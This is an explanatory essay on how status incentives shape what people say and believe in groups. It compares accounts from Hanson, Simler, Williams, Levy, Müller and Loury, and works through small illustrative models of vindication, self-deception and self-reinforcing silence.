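# Status-seeking and truth-seeking in group belief: when communities reward true statements and when they reward popular ones

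## The claim and the terms needed to test it

People gain and lose status by what they say. Status is the respect, influence and favourable treatment that a person receives from others in a group. The psychologists Gregg, Mahadevan and Sedikides define it similarly, as respect, admiration and importance in the eyes of others, and credit Anderson, Hildreth and Howland (2015). A popular statement is one that the speaker's audience approves of, whether or not it is true. Audiences can approve of false statements and disapprove of true ones, so a person who wants status sometimes has a reason to say something false or to keep quiet about something true. Philosophers, economists and psychologists have all studied how strong that reason is and whether a community can arrange for truth to bring more status than popularity does.

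In Quillette's *Persuasion and the Prestige Paradox* (2021), the essayist Rob Henderson writes that people have a mental mechanism that stops them from saying true things that could lower their status and pushes them towards false things that could raise it. "Sometimes, local norms can push against this tendency," he adds, giving the example of scientists, who can win standing among their peers by expressing truths. If the norm weakens, he expects people to go back to seeking status in whatever way gains them more of it. In a later version of the essay on his own site, *Why Dumb Ideas Capture Smart and Successful People*, he adds that clever people are better both at finding the truth and at sensing which opinions are in favour. There he relies on survey figures about self-censorship among educated Americans.

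Graham (2014) points out in *Epistemic Normativity and Social Norms* that scientists use "norm" to mean what usually happens, while philosophers use it to mean what ought to happen. A local norm has something of both. It is a shared expectation within one community about what members should say or how they should form beliefs, and members back it with approval and disapproval. A local norm need not favour truth, since a community can expect its members to praise its founder as well as to check their sources.

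### Where the claim comes from

Henderson's oldest source is the social psychologist Leon Festinger. The National Academy memoir *Leon Festinger* describes a 1950 paper in which he brought together his early work on how people compare themselves with others to establish that their beliefs are correct. He later proposed that people have a drive to find out whether their opinions are right, because wrong ones can be punishing or even fatal, and that they turn to other people's opinions when they have no physical test available. This supports Henderson less than it may seem to, because the people in Festinger's theory want to be right and treat agreement as evidence. Someone could behave exactly as the theory predicts without caring about status.

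William von Hippel, an evolutionary psychologist, comes closer. In *The Social Leap*, which Henderson quotes, he writes that human "cognitive machinery evolved to be only partially constrained by objective reality", because consensus creates much of what is valuable in social life. Talking to Dave Nussbaum in *Making the Social Leap*, he also took up the biologist Robert Trivers's idea about overconfidence, that a man who sincerely thinks himself 20 per cent better than he is will convince potential allies and partners more easily than a man who is bluffing. On that account sincerity is an advantage, so there is a reason for beliefs to shift along with words. This evolutionary story is plausible, but it concerns what would have been useful to our ancestors and does not measure what people do now.

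The economist Robin Hanson had made much the same point before Henderson, who does not mention him, in a short essay called *Are Beliefs Like Clothes?* Hanson dated it July 1997 and filed it under "Half-Baked Ideas." Clothes keep people warm and dry, but they also show others who the wearer is. Beliefs likewise guide action, but they also show others the believer's loyalties, education or independence of mind. The milder the climate, the more people dress for show. So Hanson expects people to put accuracy first where few others are watching and a mistake hurts the person who makes it, as with military missions and engineering projects. He expects them to put display first where many people care and a mistake does the believer little harm, as with large elections or abstract religious questions. *Enhancing Our Truth Orientation* (Hanson, 2009) argues again that when a belief has few direct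 personal consequences, people in effect care mainly about the image it helps them project.

Hanson thinks it is typically hard to keep private belief and outward behaviour apart. He compares this to hiding a parka under a bikini, which might make bikinis catch on in the Arctic if it were possible. He doubts that education is the cure, because people may not be putting too much weight on the social side of belief, given what they want. He has more hope for institutions such as academic journals, within which social pressure might line up better with accuracy.

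### Merit beliefs and crony beliefs

Kevin Simler supplied terms for Hanson's two roles in *Crony Beliefs* (2016), an essay on his blog Melting Asphalt. He imagines Acme Corp., a property developer in a town called Nepotsville, where firms get permits and contracts if they hire the city council's friends and relatives, and lawsuits and bad press if they refuse. So Acme hires the mayor's nephew, Robert, as a business analyst. Robert makes spreadsheets and goes to meetings like everybody else, but he is hopeless at the job. His boss works late to cover for him and nobody fires him, because his real contribution is to keep the mayor from making trouble for the company.

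In the analogy, beliefs are the brain's employees. The brain keeps a merit belief because it helps its holder act effectively in the world, and a crony belief because it makes the right impression on other people. Neither definition depends on truth, so a crony belief could turn out to be true, just as Robert could turn out to be competent. Some beliefs are useful in both ways. A worker who thinks her team is capable has a reason to stay on it, and her teammates trust her more for saying so. Simler therefore treats practical and social value as two separate scales, and reserves the labels for beliefs that score far higher on one than on the other.

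He expects people to treat the two kinds of belief differently. A father who has the wrong time for his daughter's soccer game is grateful to the neighbour who corrects him. If the father held a crony belief, he would be overconfident in it, eager to display it, reluctant to bet on it and angry when somebody challenged it.

Simler then pushes the idea too far. He says nearly everyone, on every side, holds a crony belief about climate change, because hardly anyone can take an action whose benefit depends on being right. The same is true of beliefs about the age of a distant star, yet nobody loses friends over those. Hanson's version is better here because it requires both an audience that cares about the belief and little harm to the believer from being wrong. Simler also suggests, with little confidence, that social incentives are the root cause of all our biggest thinking errors. He is right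 to hesitate, since a person living entirely alone could still believe comforting things.

Simler uses the Acme story to argue for changing how a community rewards beliefs. Suppose an executive who knows nothing about the mayor notices the shoddy work and brings in stricter performance reviews. Either the company fires Robert and the council retaliates, or the other managers work even harder to protect him. Simler argues that teaching critical thinking to one person at a time goes wrong in the same way. If peers judged one another solely for the accuracy of their beliefs, nobody would have a social reason to believe anything false. He names LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning, as a community that has agreed to try this.

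Peers cannot see accuracy directly, only whether a statement matches what they already think. A group that sets out to reward accuracy may therefore end up rewarding agreement without noticing. Rewarding accuracy works only if the group has some way of finding out who was right.

### What people believe, say and leave unsaid

Sarah Marr (1997), who replied to Hanson by email while his essay was still new, complained that he had left out communication. People can react to a belief only after its holder has somehow conveyed it. Most of the difficulty in testing Henderson's claim comes from this gap between holding a belief and conveying it.

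A councillor in a town that loves its football club privately expects a proposed new stadium to lose money. She could say so, or she could praise the plan anyway, which would be preference falsification, stating in public a view one does not hold in private. If she withheld her view because of the reaction she expected, that would be self-censorship. A year of cheering crowds might also change her mind. She would then have a socially adaptive belief, a sincere belief formed partly because holding it brings social rewards. Her praise would sound the same to the public whether she had changed her mind or was pretending. Both cases would also count as conformity, which means changing a statement or a judgement to match those of others.

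Her listeners draw conclusions about both the stadium and her. Social image concern is the weight a speaker gives to what an audience will infer about the speaker's character. In her case, the audience might infer from criticism that she doesn't care about the town. The more this concern weighs with her, the less anyone can learn from her praise about the stadium's finances. Information loss is this drop in what listeners can learn from statements when speakers adjust them to please. Her silence can also mislead. Colleagues who don't know about her doubts may count her as a supporter, and another doubter on the council may conclude that he is the only one.

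Researchers who ask people what they believe face the same problem as the gallery, because some respondents engage in expressive responding, which means answering a survey to show loyalty rather than to report a belief. Levy (2024), in *Believing in Shmeliefs*, accepts that some reports of bizarre beliefs are insincere, and also examines the possibility that some people mistake their own imaginings for beliefs. In *Belief as Attire*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founding writer of the LessWrong community, reserves the term "proper beliefs" for those that control what a person anticipates. He excludes professing, cheering and belief as a badge of membership, the last of which he credits to Hanson. One way to apply his distinction to the councillor would be to ask whether she would put her own savings into the stadium.

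Hanson's premise that people find it hard to say one thing and believe another needs some qualification, because people can hide a private reaction at least briefly. Von Hippel described to Nussbaum an experiment in Sydney in which a Chinese researcher told white Australian participants that they were about to eat her favourite food, which many regard as China's national dish. She then opened a box containing a cooked chicken foot with the toenails still on, while a hidden camera recorded their faces. One participant called it "bloody revolting", while others managed a polite excuse. Participants who did better on a test of inhibition, in which they had to name the colour a word was printed in and ignore the word itself, were better at hiding their disgust. Hiding a reaction from one host for a minute is much easier than keeping up a political pretence among friends for years, though, so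 Hanson's argument may still apply to the longer pretence.

### Three claims

Henderson's passage makes three claims without separating them, and each needs different evidence. The first is that people say more popular things and fewer unpopular ones because their status is at stake. The second is that people come to sincerely hold popular views for the same reason. Henderson asserts this too, writing that fear of losing status makes people more likely to believe them. The third is that norms can reverse this effect, so that in some communities the best way to gain status is to tell the truth.

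Evidence for one of these claims is easily mistaken for evidence for another. Henderson cites research finding that university-educated people in the Soviet Union professed support for the Communist Party at two to three times the rate of those with only a high school education. They may have been protecting their careers, have talked themselves into believing in the Party, or have supported a system that had treated them well. The figure is consistent with all three explanations. A researcher can test whether people adjust what they say to suit an audience by comparing their public and private statements. Showing that their beliefs change too requires evidence that they act on the popular view when nobody is looking or when being wrong would cost them money. The claim about norms further requires a comparison between communities, or of one community before and after its norms changed, on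 questions where the truth can be established independently.

Much agreement also has the innocent explanation Festinger had in mind, which is that people treat each other's opinions as evidence. If eleven people each have a 60 per cent chance of being right on a yes-or-no question, and they judge independently, their majority will be right about 75 per cent of the time. Someone whose own guess has a 60 per cent chance of being right is therefore reasonable to follow the majority instead. But if ten of the eleven merely copied the eleventh, she gains nothing by following them. She may be unable to tell whether they copied or judged independently.

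Deference to prestige can be sensible for a similar reason. Henderson himself calls prominence a heuristic for skill, and cites Jiménez and Mesoudi, who note that judging competence directly is error-prone and takes effort. He also reports a finding that five-year-olds copy their head teacher more readily than an equally familiar adult of the same age and sex. The children may be currying favour or making a fair guess about who knows things, and their copying alone doesn't show which. To distinguish the two, an experimenter has to hold fixed what people know about others' opinions and change only whether others will see their answer.

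### When an unpopular truth pays

Local norms of the kind Henderson describes work largely through vindication, the later, public discovery that an unpopular statement was true. A small calculation gives a sense of how likely vindication has to be. It is an illustration with invented numbers. Let a popular falsehood earn approval worth *a*. An unpopular truth costs *c* straight away and earns *R* if vindication comes, which happens with probability *q*. For a speaker who cares only about status, the truth pays better when

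*qR* − *c* > *a*, which is the same as *q* > (*a* + *c*)/*R*.

With *a* = 1, *c* = 2 and *R* = 10, the councillor needs *q* to exceed 0.3. But *q* depends on more than her confidence about the stadium. Suppose she has a 90 per cent chance of being right, there is an even chance that the town publishes honest accounts while anyone still cares, and there is then an even chance that people remember who warned them. Multiplied together, these give 0.225, so she does better by cheering even though she is nearly certain she is right.

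Suppose that those who praised the stadium lose 5 when the truth comes out. Cheering is then worth 1 − 5*q*, telling the truth is still worth 10*q* − 2, and the threshold falls to 0.2. Her *q* is 0.225, so she should speak up. She faces a truth-tracking incentive, an arrangement under which a speaker expects more status from a true statement than from a false one. A local norm could also have created this incentive in other ways, for instance by reducing the penalty for dissent or by keeping a record of who said what.

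Harsher punishment for falsehood can also make people stay silent. If silence is worth zero and the penalty for exposed falsehood rises from 5 to 10, the councillor loses status on average by either cheering or dissenting whenever *q* lies between 0.1 and 0.2, so she does best to say nothing. The harsher penalty then reduces falsehoods from people in her position without making them tell the truth more often.

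Speakers' incentives depend on what they expect, and their expectations can be wrong. In *Why Don't People Lie More?*, Gneezy and Serra-Garcia (2025) had participants record truthful and false video messages about news events. When participants had to persuade recipients, most told the truth despite an incentive to lie, because they mistakenly thought the truth would be more believable. When they did not have to persuade anyone, most followed the incentive and lied. The experimenters supplied the rewards, so the result provides little evidence about status itself. Mistaken expectations could also discourage truth-telling, as when a councillor who underrates her chances of vindication keeps quiet in a town that would have thanked her.

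## Arguments that status shapes what people believe

The philosopher Daniel Williams has argued that status changes what people believe as well as what they say. In *Socially adaptive belief* he proposes that people form some of their beliefs because of unconscious expectations about how others will react. He thinks this would give a common explanation for several psychological findings, including the reasons people invent for their own behaviour, their flattering views of themselves, and identity-protective cognition, in which people handle evidence in whatever way keeps them in good standing with their group.

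Williams restated the idea for general readers in Cardiff University's *The Social Roots of Irrationality* (2022). He starts with the philosopher Frank Ramsey's description of beliefs as the maps people steer by. Williams agrees that beliefs guide what people do, but adds that other people are always inspecting those beliefs.

### Williams's argument

The argument has four premises:

1. People reward and punish one another for their beliefs.
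2. The beliefs that earn rewards are sometimes not the ones that the evidence supports.
3. Many false beliefs cost the person who holds them very little.
4. Human minds adjust beliefs to these rewards without the believer noticing.

Few would dispute that people reward and punish each other for their beliefs. People depend on how others see them, and someone known for holding the wrong opinions can lose friends, customers or a job.

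Williams describes two ways that people can be rewarded for a belief whether or not it is accurate. They can gain from spreading it, as when they exaggerate their own talents, or when a group at war tells itself that the enemy deserves the harm it will suffer. They can also gain from what the belief shows about them. If the councillor who doubts her town's new stadium had proposed it herself, she would gain by convincing voters that it will make money. If she only wants to fit in, she gains by showing loyalty to the town. This second kind of gain doesn't require others to share the belief. A football fan can win friends with a belief that her listeners think is silly, while a salesman profits from faith in his product only if his customers come to share it.

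Voting best illustrates the premise that a mistaken belief can do its holder little harm. Suppose that a voter's mistaken view of tariffs would cost her £10,000 if it became policy, and that her vote has a one in ten million chance of deciding the election. Her mistake then costs her a tenth of a penny on average, and almost any amount of approval from her friends is worth more. Hanson expected people to choose beliefs for show when being wrong matters this little to them. But some unfounded beliefs carry serious personal risks. A woman who turns down a vaccine because her friends distrust it may end up in hospital. Williams could reply that her friends' approval matters more to her than a small risk to her health, but his argument would then depend on strong social rewards rather than on mistakes being nearly harmless to the believer.

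Most of the dispute is about whether people's beliefs respond to these rewards. People cannot believe things at will. Someone offered £1,000 to believe that there was a giraffe in the garden could not believe it after looking out of the window and seeing none. So the influence has to work through how people handle evidence. Müller (2024), in *Bad social norms rather than bad believers*, lists the ways that researchers on identity-protective cognition have suggested: people consider only some of the evidence, don't look for more, remember the parts that suit them, or put little effort into the question. A person who does any of these can honestly report that she followed the evidence she had.

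Williams accepts that people never feel social incentives shaping their beliefs. He says communities help sustain this illusion by rewarding members who find justifications for the shared view and shunning those who challenge it. This makes the theory hard to test. Williams would expect believers to sincerely deny that social incentives shape their beliefs, so their denials are not evidence for or against the theory.

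He largely rejects the long tradition that explains self-deception by what it does for the believer's own feelings, such as protecting her self-image. This matters in practice because a community can't stop painful facts from being painful, but it can change how its members treat each other. If people deceive themselves because of how others treat them, changing that treatment could make their beliefs more accurate. Henderson's hopes for local norms depend on something like this being true.

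### Beliefs as signals

The philosopher Eric Funkhouser had already argued in 2017 that some beliefs work as signals. Biologists distinguish signals from mere traces. A deer's footprints show a wolf where the deer went, but the deer doesn't leave them for that purpose. A stag's roar is a signal because the stag roars partly so that rivals will hear. So for Funkhouser to be right, people must hold some beliefs because of what those beliefs reveal about them, which on his account is that the rest of their group can count on them.

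A belief that everyone holds does not show loyalty to a particular group. Football supporters learn a lot about a councillor's loyalty if she is convinced, against every published estimate, that a new stadium will pay for itself within five years. Weak evidence can therefore make a belief more attractive to someone who wants to prove her loyalty.

### Why not simply lie?

The supporters only hear the councillor's words and see her scarf, so they would reward her just as much if she were pretending. Pretending would also leave her with an accurate view of the stadium when she came to invest her savings. Williams and Funkhouser therefore need to explain why she would actually believe what she says.

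Von Hippel and Trivers (2011), in *The evolution and psychology of self-deception*, argue that a person who deceives others gains three advantages from believing what she says. She does not show the signs of conscious deception that might give her away, she is spared the mental work of lying, and people may punish her less if the falsehood comes to light. To explain how one person can be both deceiver and deceived, von Hippel and Trivers point to divisions within the mind, such as those between conscious and unconscious memories or between automatic and controlled processes.

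Paul Christiano came to a similar view in *If we can't lie to others, we will lie to ourselves* (2016), a post on his blog, The Sideways View. He wrote that many apparent biases make sense if people badly want to look good and are not very good at lying. People would have no reason to deceive themselves in this way if they did not care how they looked or could lie perfectly. He concluded that conscious beliefs do not seem to be mostly geared to tracking reality.

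A little algebra shows how much depends on the audience's skill. Let a convincing profession earn *s*, let anyone whom the audience takes for a liar forgo *s* and lose *F* as well, and let lying take effort *e*. Sincerely believing the falsehood costs *k* in bad decisions. Sincere people sometimes come under suspicion too, so let *d* be the extra chance that the audience suspects a liar. Believing then beats lying when

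*k* < *d*(*s* + *F*) + *e*.

If audiences could not tell liars from believers and lying took no effort, the right-hand side would be zero and self-deception would never be worthwhile.

Audiences are nearly that bad at detecting lies. Bond and DePaulo (2006) pooled the results of 206 documents on lie detection and found that people without training or special aids correctly identified 47 per cent of lies but mistook 39 per cent of true statements for lies. The difference gives a *d* of 0.08. With *s* = 1, *F* = 5 and effortless lying, believing is worthwhile only if the resulting loss is less than 0.48, about half of the approval at stake.

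This weakens the case for self-deception but doesn't defeat it. Even so small an advantage makes self-deception worthwhile for the voter whose mistake costs her a tenth of a penny, though not for a surgeon deciding whether an operation works, who would do better to flatter her colleagues and operate on her private judgement. Friends also get more than one chance to notice a lie. If they heard someone's political opinions on 200 occasions and judged each one independently, with the accuracy that Bond and DePaulo found, they would suspect a liar about 94 times and a sincere believer about 78 times. That gap of 16 is more than twice the typical chance variation in either figure. Real friends remember their earlier impressions, so their judgements are not independent, but they can also watch what a person does, which a stranger in a laboratory usually can't.

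The direct evidence is mixed. In the first experiment of *Self-Deception Reduces Cognitive Load*, participants who deceived themselves reported less mental strain than participants who deceived others under the same conditions. However, self-reports are a weak measure when the subject is self-deception.

Lamba and Nityananda (2014), in *Self-Deceived Individuals Are Better at Deceiving Others*, found that observers overrated overconfident people and underrated underconfident ones. They took this as support for Trivers's theory that people deceive themselves to better deceive others. But overconfidence can come from ignorance as well as from self-deception, and being overrated could itself make people overconfident by giving them some reason to think well of themselves. Comparing overconfident with underconfident people also doesn't test the theory's claim that people who believe their own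 exaggerations deceive others better than people who knowingly bluff.

In *Good Liars Are Neither ‘Dark’ Nor Self-Deceptive* (2015), Wright, Berry and colleagues had people lie to one another and detect one another's lies in a group task. The successful liars did not score unusually high on a personality measure of self-deception. That counts against the idea that a general talent for self-deception makes people better deceivers. It is weaker evidence against Christiano, who can say that good liars have the least need to fool themselves. It also does little to challenge the main idea of von Hippel and Trivers, because people told to lie by an experimenter know they are lying.

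Trivers and his colleagues ran a more revealing experiment, which Scientific American's *Living a Lie* presents as the first evidence for an idea he had floated in 1976. They paid people to write persuasive descriptions of a man called Mark, and let them first watch as many short videos of him as they liked. Those asked to make Mark look good stopped watching sooner if the early videos showed him behaving well. They came to think better of him, and other participants found their descriptions more convincing. These writers stopped looking once they had seen what they wanted, and believed what they had seen. The experiment shows one way a motive can shape a belief, but the reward was money and hardly anyone can have cared about Mark, so it doesn't show that status has the same effect.

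### Professing, symbolising and trusting the wrong people

Marr's complaint about Hanson's essay suggests a rival explanation, that social rewards may teach people to profess things without teaching them to believe them. This would explain why some professed beliefs have so little effect on anything else. Westra, in *Symbolic Belief in Social Cognition*, discusses a television interview in which George, a supporter of the QAnon conspiracy theory, told Jordan Klepper of *The Daily Show* that Donald Trump was still president in 2021 and was running the military. Klepper asked whether Trump was then to blame for what happened in Afghanistan, and George said no. If George really believed that Trump was running the military, he should have found that question harder to answer.

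Westra explains George's case by proposing that ordinary people use two concepts of belief, rather than by concluding that he was lying. They use the epistemic concept to track what someone takes to be true, so that they can predict what she will do. They use the symbolic concept to track her social identity, and they watch one another's symbolic beliefs to enforce their community's norms. If observers expect Sally to believe her marble is in the basket and she looks in the box, they just conclude that they misjudged what she believed. But if George conceded that Trump was out of office, his friends might accuse him of disloyalty and throw him out of the group.

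Some of Westra's evidence comes from how people use "think" and "believe". Heiphetz, Landers and Van Leeuwen gave participants short stories that kept one statement the same, for example that aspirin was not a cure, but changed the reason for it. One version said that prayer works better, and another said that aspirin had failed before. Participants were much more likely to choose "believe" over "think" for the religious version. A later study found a similar pattern among speakers of English, Fante, Thai, Mandarin and Bislama, though it was weaker in Ghana. Buckwalter, Rose and Turri described Karen, a student whose parents taught her that the Sun goes round the Earth and who gives the right answers in physics class but remains ambivalent. People who agreed that a character like Karen knew a fact were more likely to deny that she "believes" it than that she "thinks" it on some level.

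If Westra is right, a group can strictly police its members' symbolic beliefs while those members keep an accurate private picture of the world. Much of the evidence that people reward and punish beliefs would then be little help in judging whether those rewards distort that picture. But people could have two concepts of belief without there being two kinds of mental state, and Westra stays more or less neutral on whether there are. George may have ordinary beliefs that contradict each other and come to mind on different occasions, as Bendaña and Mandelbaum's theory of belief would allow.

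Neil Levy explains bad beliefs by the misleading evidence around people, without appealing to social rewards. In this literature, a bad belief is one that conflicts with what the relevant experts say and that people keep despite readily available evidence against it. As Müller summarises Levy's book *Bad Beliefs* (2021), people cannot check the evidence on most questions they care about, so they rely on signs of whom to trust. Levy thinks people with bad beliefs do this much as everyone else does, but others have polluted their surroundings with misleading reports and false marks of expertise. Someone who trusts a quack with an impressive certificate may be reasoning no worse than a neighbour who trusts a real doctor with a similar one.

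Levy's account has the advantage of not requiring people to calculate social rewards unconsciously. It has more trouble explaining why people cling to some unfounded beliefs, hunt for justifications and turn on anyone who raises doubts, which is the behaviour Williams set out to explain. Someone who only wanted to know whom to trust might reasonably suspect a doubter's motives, but she would have less reason to be angry. Incentives also matter in Levy's account of the polluters. He thinks reducing the pollution will almost certainly take some coercion, because some people do not share the goal of an informed public.

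The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier also thinks people are less foolish than they seem. He and his colleagues use the term "epistemic vigilance" for the checks that listeners run on what they hear, such as whether it fits with what they already know and whether the speaker is competent and honest. Mercier thinks these checks work fairly well, and that many of the wild beliefs that get past them have little effect on what people do. Westra therefore lists him among those who think an attitude like George's is a different kind of attitude from an ordinary belief. Williams, too, calls people vigilant rather than gullible, and the self-deception theory depends on this vigilance, because people would have no need to deceive themselves if their listeners believed every lie.

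Joseph Shieber, a philosopher who studies testimony, replies that listeners attend more to a speaker's status than to her truthfulness. People's poor results in lie detection fit this view. If he is right, self-deception loses much of its purpose, because a high-status speaker could lie at little risk and a low-status speaker would gain little by being sincere.

Paying attention to status can be a sensible way to learn. Joseph Henrich and Francisco Gil-White (2001) distinguish prestige, which is deference given freely, from dominance, which rests on threats. A young hunter who cannot yet tell good technique from bad can see whom the other hunters seek out and listen to. He copies that man, and by deferring to him gets the chance to watch him closely. The opinions of prestigious people would therefore spread even if nobody gained status by adopting them. This way of learning goes wrong when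 people also copy a good hunter's views on subjects he may know little about, such as medicine.

### Müller's alternative: following the group's norms

Müller thinks many people with bad beliefs are doing what their community expects of them, not seeking social standing. They understand those expectations correctly, but the community expects the wrong things.

Müller builds on Flores's idea of an epistemic style, a more or less unified way of dealing with evidence. Styles differ in how much evidence a person needs to believe something, what kinds of evidence she accepts, whom she trusts, and whether she worries more about missing a truth or accepting a falsehood. Flores's examples include the styles of the rationalist community around forums such as LessWrong, whose members favour probabilistic reasoning, and of Black feminist thinkers, who give priority to people with personal experience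 of the matter.

Flores does not say why members of a group come to share a style. Müller attributes this to social epistemic norms, which are rules about how to inquire and how to form and share beliefs. Some are explicit, such as a rule to trust only certain experts on a certain question. Others, such as "Respect your elders", affect what people believe without mentioning belief.

Some of these norms are cooperation norms, which deal with temptation. A scientist could publish more striking results if she accepted weaker statistical evidence, but colleagues who relied on her work would be worse off. A norm of high evidential standards deters her from doing this. Müller says such norms usually work through sanctions, reputation and internalisation, in which people come to want what the norm requires for its own sake.

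Coordination norms help people who already want the truth but are unsure how to find it. Two friends looking into a medical treatment won't get far together if one trusts only clinical trials and the other trusts only patients' stories. They need a common standard, much as drivers need to agree on a side of the road. A curious person who doesn't know whom to ask may also learn this from a coordination norm. Nobody has to reward her for following it, because she wants the guidance.

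Cooperation norms and coordination norms fail in different ways. A cooperation norm fails if the community punishes cheating too lightly or punishes the wrong thing, for example by punishing liars harshly when its main problem is careless believers. The community may even reward members for accepting a false ideology. A coordination norm fails if it sends people to the wrong experts or combines badly with another norm. Müller takes an example of two norms combining badly from Rini's work on fake news. Users of a social network may share whatever is interesting, and also assume that anyone who shares a story is vouching for it. Each habit may do little harm alone, but together they lead users to treat stories shared out of interest as stories someone has vouched for.

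Müller's best case is the advice "Do your own research!" A person who follows it checks what experts say against her own sense of what is plausible. Grundmann has pointed out that scientific findings often look outrageous to people without the background, so this person will reject many true ones. She may be conscientious and not be trying to impress anyone. Following a norm can also explain beliefs that look like identity protection. A community may have a norm about which evidence counts when asking who killed President Kennedy, and a member who consults only that evidence may be following the norm without defending her identity.

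Müller concludes that persuading individuals will not be enough. Suppose someone becomes convinced that source X is more reliable than source Y, but everyone she works with relies on Y. If she switches, they will stop taking her seriously and shut her out of their inquiries, so she sticks with Y. Müller compares her to parents who privately oppose female genital mutilation but live in a society that demands it. Enough people have to change at once that each can expect others to go along. High-status members are unlikely to start this because the present arrangement suits them. Müller has more hope for people on the edge of a group who also belong to other groups.

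Müller's alternative is closer to Williams's view than it first appears. Sanctions and reputation are status incentives, so a person who obeys a cooperation norm to keep her good name is doing roughly what Henderson describes. Even the woman who sticks with Y does so partly because her colleagues would think less of her for abandoning it. The real exception is the conscientious follower of a coordination norm, who would keep to it even if nobody was watching.

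Müller also names evidence that would count against the account. If people held bad beliefs only on topics they felt strongly about, or if members of one group differed widely in how many bad beliefs they held, something other than norms would seem to explain those beliefs. Müller then weakens both tests by replying that norms can apply to particular topics and that members differ in how able and willing they are to conform. These replies make it hard to say what pattern of beliefs within a group would refute the account, though it still predicts stable differences between groups.

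### Observations that would tell the accounts apart

Researchers can distinguish sincere belief from pretence by letting people answer privately and paying them for accuracy. They cannot use these methods to tell whether Williams, Levy or Müller is right, because someone who sincerely believes a popular falsehood will probably still believe it under those conditions, however she came to believe it.

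An experimenter could learn more by varying when people find out that they will have an audience. All participants would hear a group's view on a question, and half would also hear that they would be having lunch with the group. Everyone would then look through the evidence and answer in private for money. If Williams is right, those expecting the lunch should search more selectively and end up closer to the group's view, even if they have nothing to gain by their private answers. Levy, Henrich and Gil-White give no reason to expect a difference, because both halves know the same things about whom to trust. The lunch should be purely social, since people who expected to work with the group would have Müller's reason for adopting its standards.

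Levy's account can be tested differently. If it is right, adding reliable people with the right accents and credentials to a community that has been listening to unreliable ones should improve its beliefs, even if the community still dislikes the conclusions. If members instead disown the newcomers as soon as they say something unwelcome, that supports Williams's account.

Müller notes that information about what people do can shift a coordination norm, whereas a cooperation norm probably won't shift until the sanctions change. Researchers could therefore test whether members of a group follow it for guidance or to protect their standing by telling them that most members already consult some mainstream source. Those who want guidance should start consulting it, and those who fear for their standing should wait until the penalties end. The test would not fully separate the two motives, because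 learning that most members already consult the source also makes punishment seem less likely.

People who move between communities may provide the most informative evidence. If Williams is right, a newcomer's beliefs should shift towards whatever brings status in the new community, most of all on questions where being wrong does little harm. A newcomer who adopts a coordination norm learns a way of handling evidence, so her beliefs should also change on questions where her new community favours no particular answer.

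## Signalling models of what people say in public

Even people whose private beliefs are unaffected by social rewards have to decide what to say. Economists study that decision with signalling models, in which people cannot see one another's character and infer it from what each person says or does. Such a model is in equilibrium when listeners correctly interpret what people say, and nobody could do better by speaking differently given those interpretations.

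Bernheim (1994) gave a general version in *A Theory of Conformity*. People in his model care about both their own tastes and their status, which depends on what others think they are like. They act on their own tastes when status matters little, but when it matters enough, many people with different tastes follow one rigid standard of behaviour. Glenn Loury, another economist, applied similar reasoning to public debate in the same year.

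### How silence makes an unpopular statement more damning

Loury (1994), in *Self-Censorship in Public Discourse*, starts by observing that when someone argues for a policy, listeners want to know her aims as well as whether she is right, because a speaker with different aims may be trying to mislead them. Loury thinks this is sensible, since people have good reason to accept an unwelcome fact more readily from someone who shares their values.

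Speakers know that listeners infer their values from what they say, and they choose their words accordingly. Loury supposes that the people most faithful to a community's values are mostly also those who most want to stay in good standing there, and that the community already shuns anyone who offends those values. Someone who says something that offends them is then more likely than average to be unfaithful, because the faithful had more to lose by saying it. Faithful members who have doubts foresee this conclusion and keep quiet. That leaves people who don't share the values to make such statements, so listeners have even better grounds for suspecting whoever does.

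Loury's fullest example comes from American universities in the 1980s, when students demanded that their colleges sell shares in companies doing business in South Africa. Some college presidents hated apartheid but doubted that selling would help. Loury finds it plausible that these presidents minded the students' anger more than other presidents did, and so gave in early. Those who still resisted were then increasingly people with no record of supporting progressive causes, which made it harder for any remaining liberal doubter to speak. Loury claims only that universities sold the shares without properly debating the effects, not that selling was a mistake. The example shows how such a process could work, but it is weak evidence that it did, because he offers no figures on who resisted or why and names three prominent opponents with solid liberal reputations.

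A speaker can't easily avoid suspicion by announcing that she means well. Loury's example is the phrase "Some of my best friends are...", which listeners now take as a warning that something bigoted is coming. The disclaimer shows that the speaker knows how her remark will sound, and listeners wonder what sort of person would still want to make it. Complaining about the limits on speech doesn't help either, because people with something to hide have the most to gain from complaining.

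One of Loury's cases fits his theory badly. Philipp Jenninger, the president of the West German parliament, had to resign in 1988 after a speech on the fiftieth anniversary of the Kristallnacht pogrom. He had voiced, as if thinking aloud, what ordinary Germans of the 1930s thought about Hitler and the Jews. Yet everyone agreed that Jenninger was a fierce anti-Nazi, so his listeners can't have inferred from the speech that he wasn't. Loury admits the mismatch in a note, and suggests that some people wanted to punish Jenninger so that real neo-Nazis would not feel freer to speak. People who punish for that reason are defending a rule, and may punish someone whose character they never doubted.

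Loury's assumption about the faithful is also questionable. He mentions the economist Albert Hirschman's point that a member who criticises her group for its own good, knowing that it will punish her, may be showing true loyalty. If most critics were like that, listeners would think better of a person for criticising. Critics therefore have less to fear in a community whose loyal members often criticise it.

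### An illustration of self-reinforcing silence

A small calculation with invented numbers shows how far this process can go. Suppose 20 per cent of speakers belong to a disliked type who always say B, whatever the evidence. The other 80 per cent look at the evidence, and half of them find it supports B, so 40 per cent of all speakers have honest grounds for saying B. Each of these people values honesty at *h*, which is spread evenly from 0 to 1 among them. If she says B, she loses reputation equal to *w* times the listener's probability that someone who says B is the disliked type. If she avoids saying B, she loses no reputation, because the disliked type always say it.

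Let *s* be the share of people with evidence for B who say so. B-speakers then make up 0.2 + 0.4*s* of all speakers, and the listener's probability that one of them is the disliked type is

*p* = 0.2/(0.2 + 0.4*s*) = 1/(1 + 2*s*).

A person with evidence for B says so if *h* is greater than *wp*. Because *h* runs evenly from 0 to 1, the share who speak is 1 − *wp*, or zero if *wp* is 1 or more. An equilibrium in which some of them speak therefore requires

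*s* = 1 − *w*/(1 + 2*s*).

Multiplying out gives (1 − *s*)(1 + 2*s*) = *w*, or 2*s*² − *s* + (*w* − 1) = 0, and so

*s* = (1 ± √(9 − 8*w*))/4.

At *w* = 1 the solutions are one half and zero, but zero is unstable. If 1 per cent of those with evidence for B spoke up, suspicion would fall enough for about 2 per cent to find speaking worthwhile, then about 4 per cent, and so on until half were speaking.

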